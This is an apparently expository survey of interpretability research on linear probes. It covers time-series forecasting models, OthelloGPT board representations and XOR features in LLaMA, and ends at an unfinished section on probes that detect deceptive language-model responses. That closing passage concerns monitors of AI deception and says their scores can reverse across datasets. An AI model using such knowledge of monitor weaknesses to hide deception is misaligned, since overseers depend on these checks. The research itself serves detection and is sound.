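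They separated the trained and untrained networks by reversing the prediction and measuring how much of the activations' variance the targets explain. At a width of 1,024, the targets explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20% in an untrained one. With a real series, though, a network could represent many properties well and still score low on this measure for each of them, because each property may explain only a small part of the activations.

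How much training adds depends on the target as well as on the network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers to read a whole number's digits and output half the number if it is even, or three times the number plus one if it is odd. When numbers are written in base 8, the remainder after division by 8 is the last digit. A linear probe read such remainders perfectly from the trained encoder, from one with random weights and from the digits themselves. The trained encoder was clearly better for the first digit of the output, which depends on several input digits. In a drug-discovery model, training made almost no difference to any property tested. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a probe score for drug-likeness of 0.586 with trained weights and 0.581 with random ones.

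A drop in score from an old target to a new one therefore needs the same check as a high score. The probe on MOMENT scores 0.632 for cadence and 0.437 for domain, a drop of 0.195. With random weights, the drop is 0.147, from 0.556 to 0.409. About three quarters of the drop is therefore present without training, so most of it probably reflects the labels themselves, including that domain has three classes and cadence only two.

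## Parameters that can be read but do not guide the forecast

A network may use the information that a probe reads for some targets and not for others, but each causal test so far has covered only one target. Erasing the low–high distinction from Chronos-Bolt with LEACE gave an unclear result. Mavani and colleagues found that in Toto, activations from bursty series changed a probe's reading but did not consistently make the forecasts burstier. Yang and colleagues tested many targets under one protocol, changing one parameter of an artificial series at a time and checking whether the forecast changed as it should.

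### Matched histories

The study covers nine frozen forecasting models and 13 generating laws, such as a straight trend, a sine wave and a pulse. For each test, Yang and colleagues generated two histories with the same noise and settings except for one parameter, such as the slope. The generator also produces each history's future, and the difference between the two futures is the reference change, the change that the forecast should show. Most histories have 256 samples, and the forecasts cover the next 16.

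The study's probe score, called accessibility, is the ratio r / r*. Here r is the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values, and r* is the same correlation for an informed observer who knows the law and the other parameters. For Chronos-2 and the frequency of a sine wave, r is about 0.79 and r* is 0.99, so accessibility is 0.80.

The forecast response starts from a coefficient for each pair of histories:

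u = Σ (fₕ − f̄)(gₕ − ḡ) / Σ (gₕ − ḡ)²

where fₕ is the change in the forecast h steps ahead, gₕ is the reference change at that step, and the bars mark averages over the forecast. The response is the average of u over all pairs and sizes of change, divided by the same average for the informed observer's forecasts. A response of 1 matches the observer, 0 means that the forecast doesn't change in the expected shape at all, and a negative value means that it changes in the opposite shape.

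Suppose a steeper slope should change the next four values by 10, 11, 12 and 13, but the forecast changes by 10, 10.4, 10.8 and 11.2. After subtracting the averages, the reference change is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the forecast change is −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The second set is 0.4 times the first, so the coefficient u is 0.4. If the observer's coefficient is 0.8, the response is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A forecast change of 10, 9.6, 9.2 and 8.8 would give a response of −0.5, because the forecast still rises at every step, but by less each time when it should rise by more.

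Subtracting the averages makes the test much stricter. In the trend experiment, the line pivots on the middle of the history, so a change in slope moves the line a long way by the end of the history. A model that only repeated the last value would score 0.94 with the averages left in, although its forecast has no slope, and 0 with them removed. Over all the models and parameters in the main comparison, the median agreement before dividing by the observer's score is 0.84 with the averages left in and 0.42 with them removed. The forecasts therefore follow changes in level much better than changes in shape.

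### High accessibility, uneven response

The main comparison covers seven laws with one parameter each, which makes 63 combinations of model and parameter. Accessibility is above 0.95 in 42 of them, but the median response over all 63 is 0.46. Twenty of those 42 combinations have a response below 0.5, including five with a negative response. The table shows three of the seven parameters. Seasonal dependence is how strongly each value depends on the value one period earlier.

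| Model | Slope: accessibility | Slope: response | Frequency: accessibility | Frequency: response | Seasonal: accessibility | Seasonal: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
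| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

For slope, the probe score does not predict how the forecast responds. In eight models, accessibility is between 0.998 and 0.999, but responses range from −0.82 to 0.92.

For frequency and seasonal dependence, accessibility varies more between models and predicts which of them respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.82. Accessibility does not predict the size of the response, which never exceeds 0.64 for frequency or 0.71 for seasonal dependence. With only nine models, the correlations may also just mean that better models score higher on both accessibility and response.

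Two parameters of the same series can rank in opposite orders on accessibility and response, so the more readable one can be the wrong choice for a causal claim. One of the laws with several parameters describes how heat from a periodic source spreads through a material. The source's frequency has an accessibility of at least 0.98 in every model, but no model's response to it exceeds 0.56. The time the heat takes to spread has an accessibility of only 0.62 to 0.89, yet six models respond to it at 0.76 to 0.96.

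Poor forecasting explains only part of the gap. In 49 of the 63 combinations, the model forecast better than a simple baseline on separate validation data. In this group, the median agreement with the reference, before dividing by the observer's score, rises from 0.42 to 0.64, but agreement is still negative in five combinations.

The informed observer also has an unfair advantage on some laws. For pulse width, it is given the pulse's centre, and without that information its coefficient drops from 0.98 to 0.77. Eight of the 20 combinations with high accessibility and a weak response concern pulse width. Dividing by 0.77 instead of 0.98 would raise only one of these eight, Toto's, above 0.5, so the advantage hardly affects the overall result.

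### The same frequency under less noise

Frequency looks harder to read here than in Aionoscope, but the signals are also much worse. The sine waves have an amplitude of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.43, and some periods are so long that the history covers only a fraction of a cycle.

Yang and colleagues also tested single waves with less noise and two to eight cycles per history. On these signals, Chronos-2 had an accessibility of 0.999 and a response of 1.02. Moirai's accessibility also rose, to 0.983, but its response was still only 0.08. A weak response can therefore come from difficult signals in one model and from something more basic in another, and testing only one set of signals would not distinguish these causes.

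*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) likewise found that Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 forecast waves with the right wavelength at every setting tried, from 5 to 100 samples. The noise in the test waves was only a twentieth of the amplitude. The evaluation also scored only the strongest frequency in the forecast, so a wave with the wrong amplitude or phase would still pass.

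The choice of measure matters even more for autoregressive series. The best forecast of such a series is a smooth curve back to the mean, which will look more persistent than a noisy history even if the model has estimated the persistence correctly. Jander and colleagues find that neighbouring values are more alike in the forecasts than in the histories and conclude that both models overestimate persistence, but a correct estimate would also produce this difference. Yang and colleagues compare the forecast with the expected curve, and for a similar law they report responses of 0.79 for Chronos-2 and 0.82 for TimesFM 2.5.

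### Why some forecasts reverse the slope

Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL have negative responses to slope because their forecasts tend to bend back instead of continuing the line. Yang and colleagues measured this without changing any parameter by regressing the tilt of each forecast on the slope of its history. A coefficient of 1 means the forecast continues the line. The three models had coefficients of −0.82, −0.86 and −1.36. Over all nine models, the rank correlation between this coefficient and the response to slope was 0.97.

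In these three models, a probe trained to identify the law from the activations correctly classified 87% to 96% of trends and never classified one as a series that returns to its mean. Confusion between the two is therefore not the explanation, at least in the activations.

TimesFM 2.5 provides the clearest evidence that a probe score can't show whether a parameter guides the forecast. It has two output heads that turn the same activations into forecasts, one trained to predict the median and the other the mean. Agreement with the reference change in slope is 0.92 for the median head and 0.65 for the mean head. Any probe on the shared activations has the same score for both heads, so the difference must arise after the layer that the probe reads.

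TimesFM 3 has the opposite combination for slope, with an accessibility of 0.37 and a response of 1.01. When a slope is steep enough, the program fits a straight line to the history, subtracts it before running the transformer, and adds the line's continuation to the forecast afterwards. The probe's accessibility was about 0 in the 48% of test histories where this happened and about 0.99 in the rest. With the step switched off, accessibility rose to at least 0.998. It had been 0.997 on an earlier set of series with gentler slopes, so widening the target's range alone turned a near-perfect probing result into a poor one. The low score can't show whether the forecasts depend on slope, because the slope information bypasses the activations.

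### Editing the activations

A weak response could mean that the later layers cannot produce the right forecast from the activations, or that changing the parameter does not change the activations in the right way. To distinguish these possibilities, Yang and colleagues edited the activations directly. For each input, they calculated how small changes at one layer would affect the 16 forecast values and solved for a small edit that should produce the reference change. They then applied the edit and ran the rest of the network.

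The edits worked in all 63 combinations, with a median agreement of 1.00 and little error in shape. This rules out the first explanation but shows little else, because the method calculates the edit from the correct answer and can adjust thousands of activations to match only 16 numbers. Yang and colleagues state that an effective edit does not show that the model naturally uses that direction.

The edits for different inputs also had much in common. Restricting them to 16 shared directions typically kept 90% of the effect. To test whether the network has a compact set of directions for slope and another for frequency, the study shuffled the targets. Each input's edit then had to produce the reference change for another input under the same law. The shuffled edits needed the same number of directions as the correct ones in 51 of the 63 combinations, and the correct targets did better on both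 measures of compactness in only six. The compactness therefore seems to reflect how the network produces forecasts in general, rather than a link between a parameter and particular inputs.

This control is uninformative for trend, because the same change in slope produces the same reference change for every input, so shuffling leaves the targets unchanged. This explains at most nine of the 51 ties.

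The study then compared these edits with the change in activations that the parameter itself causes. The two were almost unrelated in direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.028, and 99.6% of the natural change (measured by squared length) lay in directions that have no immediate effect on the forecast. That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because a random change would have about 99.9% of its squared length in such directions. In Chronos-2, the edited activations comprise 13,824 numbers, and to a first approximation at most 16 directions among them can affect 16 forecast values. The better evidence is that the natural change, passed through the same linear approximation, produces a median of only 0.28 of the reference response.

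Yang and colleagues also trained a linear readout to predict the required edit from the original activations. Its edits had a median agreement of 0.58, compared with 0.23 for one fixed direction used on every input. In a smaller test on 16 combinations, the readout reached 0.59 and a direction taken from the parameter probe reached 0.03. Moving the activations along the probe's direction hardly affected the forecast.

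### Real backgrounds and effects between series

To check that the gap is not limited to artificial signals, Yang and colleagues added trends and sine waves to real measurements. Probes still read the added component well, with a median correlation of 0.94. On ETTh1, a dataset from an electricity transformer, agreement with the expected change was −1.40 for added trends a quarter as large as the normal variation in the history, and −0.62 for trends equally large. For sine waves, it rose from 0.09 to 0.67.

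The result depends heavily on the background series. At full strength, agreement for trends was 0.89 on electricity consumption and 0.71 on weather data. The expected change assumes that the added component continues. A weak trend in a fluctuating series could be a temporary drift that a forecast may reasonably reverse, so the negative values at low strength are not necessarily mistakes.

In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) found a similar gap when the target was the effect of one series on another. Some forecasting models accept a planned future for a control variable, such as a price, so a user can compare forecasts under two plans. If a third variable drives both the control and the outcome, their association exaggerates the effect of changing the control. In Chronos-2, probes distinguished data with such a common cause from data with a randomised control 96% of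 the time, and they predicted the true effect with an R² of 0.71 even when the common cause was present. Yet when the true effect was zero, the model's forecasts implied an average effect of 0.47.

With randomised data, the forecasts implied an effect of 0.81 to 0.97 when the true value was 1, so Bai's conclusion that they use none of this information is slightly too strong. The forecasts do not adequately correct for the common cause. Simple regression statistics from the raw input predicted the effect better than the probe did, with an R² of 0.997, so the activations preserve this information rather than add to it.

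### The fit changes the direction

When a probe's direction fails to move the output, the network may not use the target, or the probe may have found a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, separated these explanations by fitting the same activations and target in three ways. Ordinary least squares minimises only prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights. Distributed alignment search learns a direction by trying interventions and keeping what moves the output correctly, without using prediction error.

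The experiments used two networks. The first is a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the probe's target is the exact probability of each state given the sequence so far. The second is the language model Llama-2-7B, and the target is a person's year of birth. The Llama experiment replaced the model's activations for one person along the probe's direction with those for another, to test whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's.

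| Network | Method | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
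| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Intervention-trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares direction gave the best predictions and the worst interventions on both networks. In Llama, intervening along it gave an error of 13.7, the same as without intervening. A researcher who tested only that direction would wrongly conclude that the model's answer does not depend on a linear representation of the birth year.

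The reason is in the formula for the weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, s² is the variance of the activations, and n is the number of examples. Least squares has λ = 0. Suppose that one direction, which the network uses, has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, and another, which it doesn't use, has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01, and the probe points along the used one.

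Activations in Llama also vary about 13 times as much along the ridge direction as along the least-squares direction, so swapping two people's values along the least-squares direction barely changes the network's state. Emneby and colleagues searched all combinations of the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights and found none that changed the answer.

Testing on held-out data reveals the problem only sometimes. In Llama, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But on the small transformer, least squares predicted about ten times better than ridge even on held-out sequences, and its direction still had no effect on the forecast.

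Ridge regression is not guaranteed to find a direction that the network uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest error after intervention, and in the main experiments they used the same data to choose the penalty and to report the results, which favours ridge. In Llama, even the best penalty only halves the error. Still, each ridge probe was fitted only to the target, and they chose among about a dozen penalties, so the probe is unlikely to have come within 30° of the intervention-trained direction by luck. The formula covers numerical targets, and the study did not test probes for categories.

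As in the regression case, large weights in a probe that classified statements as true or false were, on their own, a poor guide to what the language model Gemma-2-9B uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them by how closely they align with the probe's weights. Only about 12% of the top features were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features from the top of this ranking changed about 6% of answers, compared with 17.6% when the selection also took into account how active each feature is.

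### Keeping the fit comparable when the target changes

These results complicate the advice to keep the method fixed and change only the target. If one study fits frequency with ridge regression and another fits phase with least squares, an intervention may work for frequency and fail for phase even if the network uses both equally.

Using the same numerical penalty for both targets is not enough either. The target's units do not affect the probe's direction, but the number of examples does, because the formula contains λ/n. With λ = 10,000 and 8,000 examples, the weight along a direction with a variance of 4 is 76% of its least-squares value. With 800 examples it is 24%, and the weights along directions with much lower variance are almost zero. The best layer for the new target may also have larger or smaller activations, which would change the penalty's effect.

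It makes more sense to fix the rule for choosing the penalty. For both targets, a researcher can try the same wide range of λ/n relative to the variance of the activations, choose a value by the same criterion on one set of examples, and report the result on another. Held-out prediction is the right criterion if the claim is only that a target is linearly recoverable, but the effect of an intervention is better if the claim is that the direction affects the output, provided the correct output after the intervention is known. Showing both scores over the whole range of penalties would reveal whether the second target has no effective direction or just needs a different penalty.

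Yang and colleagues chose penalties by how well the probes predicted, which may have contributed to the weak effect of the probe directions in the forecasting study. The choice of penalty cannot explain the weak and reversed forecast responses in the test with matched histories, because that test changes the input and involves no probe. LEACE also avoids the problem, because it uses the activations and labels, rather than a probe's weights, to calculate what to erase.

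## Piece colour in Othello, and targets that combine other targets

A probe can also fail because of how the researcher defined the target. If a network encodes two simple variables linearly and the target combines them, a linear probe may find almost nothing. The best-known case is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for the colour of a piece had error rates above 20%, but when other researchers relabelled the pieces, the error fell below 1% in the same network.

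### From black and white to mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model receives only the list of squares played so far, without the board or the rules, and predicts the next move. Yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

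To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty, which averages to about 46% over a whole game. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would get half of the other 54% wrong, or 27% of all squares. Linear probes on an untrained network had almost exactly that error rate. The linear probes on the trained network therefore detected little more than which squares were occupied.

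Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error as low as 1.7%. Their error was about 25% on the untrained network, so the low error depended on what the network had learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Nanda had already described the idea in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World*. The table shows the lowest error over all layers.

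| Probe | Labels | Untrained, Li and colleagues | Trained, Li and colleagues | Trained, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | | | 0.4% |

Nanda and colleagues also report a random-weights baseline, but its accuracy of about 35% is lower than a probe would get by always predicting "empty". Li and colleagues' untrained network is the better comparison.

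Both groups also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues edited the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues instead added a single vector from the linear probe to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, against 2.73.

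Neither study compared its edits with random ones, but a random edit would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a particular altered board. The causal evidence is therefore strong, as it already was with the black and white labels. The new labels reversed only the conclusion about the form of the representation.

Nanda and colleagues then probed the same network for another target, whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. A linear probe reached an F1 score of 0.97. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This is a clear effect, but 29% of the errors remained, compared with 4% after the intervention that flipped a disc between "mine" and "yours".

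### Why a linear probe cannot read the colour

A disc's colour follows from whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player ("mine") and 0 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let t be 1 if white is about to move and 0 if black is.

| Disc | To move | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 0 | Black |
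| Yours | White | 0 | 1 | Black |
| Yours | Black | 0 | 0 | White |
| Mine | White | 1 | 1 | White |

The disc is black when exactly one of m and t is 1. This is exclusive-or (XOR), which no linear probe can compute from m and t alone. Suppose a probe gives the score w₁m + w₂t + b, where a positive score means black and a negative score means white. The two black cases require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two white cases require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

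A linear probe can still get three of the four cases right, for example by answering "black" unless m and t are both 0. If the cases are equally common, its accuracy is 75%. But probes usually minimise log-loss, which makes them do worse here. The average of (m, t) is (0.5, 0.5) for both black and white discs, so by the theorem behind LEACE, the best linear fit gives each colour a probability of 0.5. This explains why the linear probes on OthelloGPT had an error near 27%. Getting three of the four cases right would have reduced the error to about 13.5%.

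A linear probe can separate black from white perfectly if it also reads one nonlinear feature, p = max(0, m + t − 1), which a single unit of an ordinary network can compute. This feature is 1 when m and t are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The score m + t − 2p is then 1 for both black cases and 0 for both white ones. With p available, a linear probe can compute any yes-or-no function of m and t, because the four points no longer lie in one plane.

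The nonlinear probes succeeded because their hidden layer can supply p for each square. They failed on the untrained network because that network had not computed m, which is the hard part of the problem.

### What later Othello studies add

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) refitted the probes on the same network and added the input baseline that the earlier studies lacked. The baseline uses which player placed each disc and how long ago, but does not track which discs later moves flipped. It classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, and 81% as mine, theirs or empty. The linear colour probe scored 74%, below the baseline. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

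The nonlinear colour probe reached 89% in Garg's study, compared with 98.7% in Nanda and colleagues' study. Garg had about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than the original work, but the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" succeeded with the same amount of data. A badly chosen label can therefore also make a probe need more data, because the probe has to learn how the variables combine as well as the variables themselves.

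Garg's baselines also point to a probable error in the table Nanda and colleagues published. The table lists 90.9% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" at the start of the network, where the activations contain only the latest move and its place in the game. Garg's baseline reached only 66% even with the last four moves. The figures in that row probably belong one layer later, which affects any comparison of the layer at which a new target becomes readable.

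These three studies use the same trained weights, so they cannot show that other networks represent the board in the same way. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

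*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the relative labels and divides the target further, treating the square and the owner of the disc as separate concepts instead of fitting an unrelated probe to every square. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies a different target in the same network, using activations from after layer 5 to look for signs that a move broke the rules.

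### Can language models' activations reveal any XOR?

OthelloGPT does not make colour linearly readable, although one extra feature per square would be enough. Large language models may behave differently. In the discussion of a Google DeepMind paper, Rohin Shah suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features will often linearly represent their XOR too, even if the XOR has no obvious use. Sam Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (January 2024) that Shah had been right.

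Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half of all the statements began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". The three features were whether the statement starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. Marks took activations at the final full stop from layer 14 of the language model LLaMA-2-13B, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest. Probes for the XORs of these features were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate. Probes for XORs were also this accurate when random text was followed by unrelated words, such as "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

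The XOR of "true" and "not" is weak evidence for the claim because it encodes whether the city is in the country, which is useful for a model to represent. If the city is in the country, the statement without "not" is true and the statement with "not" is false; otherwise the reverse holds. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no useful meaning, so it is stronger evidence.

Marks also shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but probes for their XOR no longer beat the 75% accuracy that a linear probe can get from the two features alone. Decoding the XOR above that level therefore seems to depend on training.

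Some accuracies on the shuffled model were well below 50%, which led commenters to question the data. The random split caused the low accuracies. Each country appears equally often in true and false statements, so one that appears mostly in true statements in the training set must appear mostly in false ones in the test set. A probe that learns this accidental pattern will do worse than chance on the test set. Marks then reran the experiments on 10,000 inputs to reduce the effect.

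The flaw cannot explain the near-perfect XOR scores. Each statement and its negation begin with the same name, but only one contains "not", so they have opposite labels for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". A probe that memorised cities and countries would do worse on that target.

### The replication that stopped at 75%

A commenter tried the same idea on a different model and different text. They put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon product reviews and probed an internal model for the name, for whether the review was positive, and for the XOR of the two. Accuracy was above 90% on the first two but at most about 75% on the XOR, depending on the layer. The commenter expressed low confidence and promised an update.

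Weak components cannot explain the result. If two readings are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, combining them gives the correct XOR 82% of the time, because the XOR is correct when both readings are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). The information was therefore available, but a linear probe did no better than it could have without an XOR feature.

Marks asked for the dataset and offered to try it on LLaMA-2-13B. The commenter described the data, and the thread contains no later result from either of them. The disagreement was never resolved, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to explain it:

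- The models differ, and nothing public describes the internal one.
- "Not" is a single word, while the sentiment of a review depends on the whole text.
- Marks's statements follow one short template, while the reviews vary in length, subject and style.

The template may matter most. Another commenter proposed that a model might process "not" slightly differently after "Alice" than after "Bob". This small interaction is enough for an XOR probe if everything else stays nearly constant, but larger differences could hide it in varied reviews. The replication also lacked a positive control. Running Marks's city statements through the internal model would have shown whether the model or the target made the difference.

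Another test in the thread suggests that the result is not universal. On Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, an XOR probe exceeded 75% only at the last layer and only at training step 16,000. The experiments show that a linear probe can read some useless XORs from at least one large model, but not that the pattern holds for all features, which Shah had never claimed.

### Where the extra feature could come from

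The participants did not settle why probes can read such XORs from LLaMA-2-13B. Shah distinguished two kinds of explanation. The combinations may help the model predict text, so training rewards them, or they may be by-products of other computations. Marks leaned towards a by-product explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many features that each correlate slightly with the XOR.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, shows how by-products can arise in a small network. It learned to compute whether both members of each pair among 100 inputs were on, using far fewer neurons than there were pairs. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, its neurons fall into four groups, depending on whether each input raises or lowers their activity. Newgas gives these approximate outputs:

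| v₁ | v₂ | A: both raise | B1: v₁ raises, v₂ lowers | B2: v₁ lowers, v₂ raises | C: both lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network was never trained on XOR, but the sum (20/3)·B1 + (20/3)·B2 − (40/3)·C gives its values exactly, as 0, 1, 1 and 0. Reading v₁ alone takes smaller weights. One solution, 4A + (8/3)·B1 − 4·B2 − (8/3)·C, has weights with a Euclidean norm of about 6.8, compared with 16.3 for the XOR. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to learn v₁ rather than the XOR when both fit the training data.

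Newgas got a similar pattern with random weights in the first layer, while the XOR was not readable in Marks's shuffled model. These results are compatible. Newgas's test used 10,000 neurons for 100 inputs and read the neurons directly, which left ample room for accidental combinations, whereas a language model has to fit many more features into a few thousand dimensions.

### When the second feature never changes

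If a linear probe can read the XOR of two features, that creates a problem even for a researcher who only wants to probe for one of them. Suppose the researcher trains a probe for feature a on data in which feature b is always false. Then a and a XOR b have the same value in every example, and the probe may learn either one or a mixture. When b is true, a and a XOR b have opposite values, so a probe that learned the XOR will be wrong about a.

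The outcome depends on how strongly the network represents a and the XOR of a and b. Let a be +1 or −1, and let x be the XOR, also coded as +1 or −1. Suppose one direction in the activations carries A·a and another carries K·x. A probe that points from the average of one class to the average of the other weights these directions by A and K, so its output is A²a + K²x. In training, where b is false, x equals a and the output is (A² + K²)a. When b is true, x equals −a and the output is (A² − K²)a.

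- If the two are equally strong, the output is zero for every example and the probe is useless.
- If the XOR is half as strong, the answers stay correct, but the margin falls by 40%, from 1.25 to 0.75 when A is 1. Noise will then cause more errors.
- If the XOR is stronger, the probe gives the wrong answer every time.

Marks pointed out that if all features were equally strong, almost any change of data should break a linear probe. This doesn't usually happen, probably because most XORs are weak. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" appeared among the top three directions of variation, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" also worked on those beginning with "Bob".

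The same kind of probe transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Here the XOR is the natural feature described above, whether the city is in the country, so it may be as strong as truth itself. Garg collects the published scores of truth probes by Marks and Tegmark that show how serious this can be:

| Training statements | Test statements | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
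| Cities | Negated cities | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.96 | 0.99 |

An accuracy of 0.07 means the probe's answers were almost completely reversed. The first number is larger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements worked on negated statements about a new subject.

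The low scores do not prove that the probes learned an XOR. Garg trained classifiers on the wording alone, without a language model, and their predictions also reversed, with accuracies of 0.35 on negated cities and 0.00 on "smaller than". The negated cities repeat each pair of city and country with the opposite label, so a classifier that memorised the pairs would also reverse its predictions. Either way, the remedy is to vary the second feature during training so that all four combinations occur.

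A colour probe trained on OthelloGPT using only positions with black to move would learn "mine", meaning that a disc belongs to the player to move, and would seem almost perfect. With white to move, it would get the colour of nearly every disc wrong.

### Looking for a better label after a failure

When a linear probe fails, the network may therefore still encode the information in another form. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded on the trained network but not on the untrained one, a clue that the trained network had already computed most of what was needed and only a simple step remained. That step is an XOR for colour, while for phase it is replacing the angle with its sine and cosine.

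A researcher who suspects an XOR can split the data by the second variable and fit a separate linear probe to each half. In OthelloGPT, one colour probe should work well on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move, with the weights for the two colours swapped. If both probes fail, this particular XOR is not the explanation.

The right label is hard to guess in advance because XOR is symmetrical. Colour is the XOR of ownership and turn, and ownership is also the XOR of colour and turn. A person looking at a board sees colour as basic and ownership as derived, but nothing in the game's logic makes either one more basic. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network for this reason.

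When many labels are tried, one may succeed by chance or because it already contains part of the answer. The Othello relabelling avoids the second problem because it adds only whose turn it is, a single yes-or-no fact about the whole position that reveals nothing about any particular square. A label that took account of which moves had flipped a disc would already include some of the computation the network is supposed to do. A label chosen after a failure also needs a test on new data.

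The original negative result still holds despite the better label, because colour as Li and colleagues defined it is not linearly recoverable from OthelloGPT beyond what can be predicted from simple facts about the moves. Lee and colleagues use this case to argue that a claim about linear representation has to specify the feature's definition as well as the model, layer and dataset.

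## Deception probes: one name, several targets

With deception, it is easy to change a probe's target without noticing, whereas the researchers who relabelled the Othello discs knew they were changing theirs. Every deception dataset sorts responses into honest and deceptive, but each has its own rule for what counts as deceptive. When researchers have trained probes on one dataset and applied them unchanged to others, the scores have ranged from nearly perfect to almost completely reversed.

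### The Apollo study

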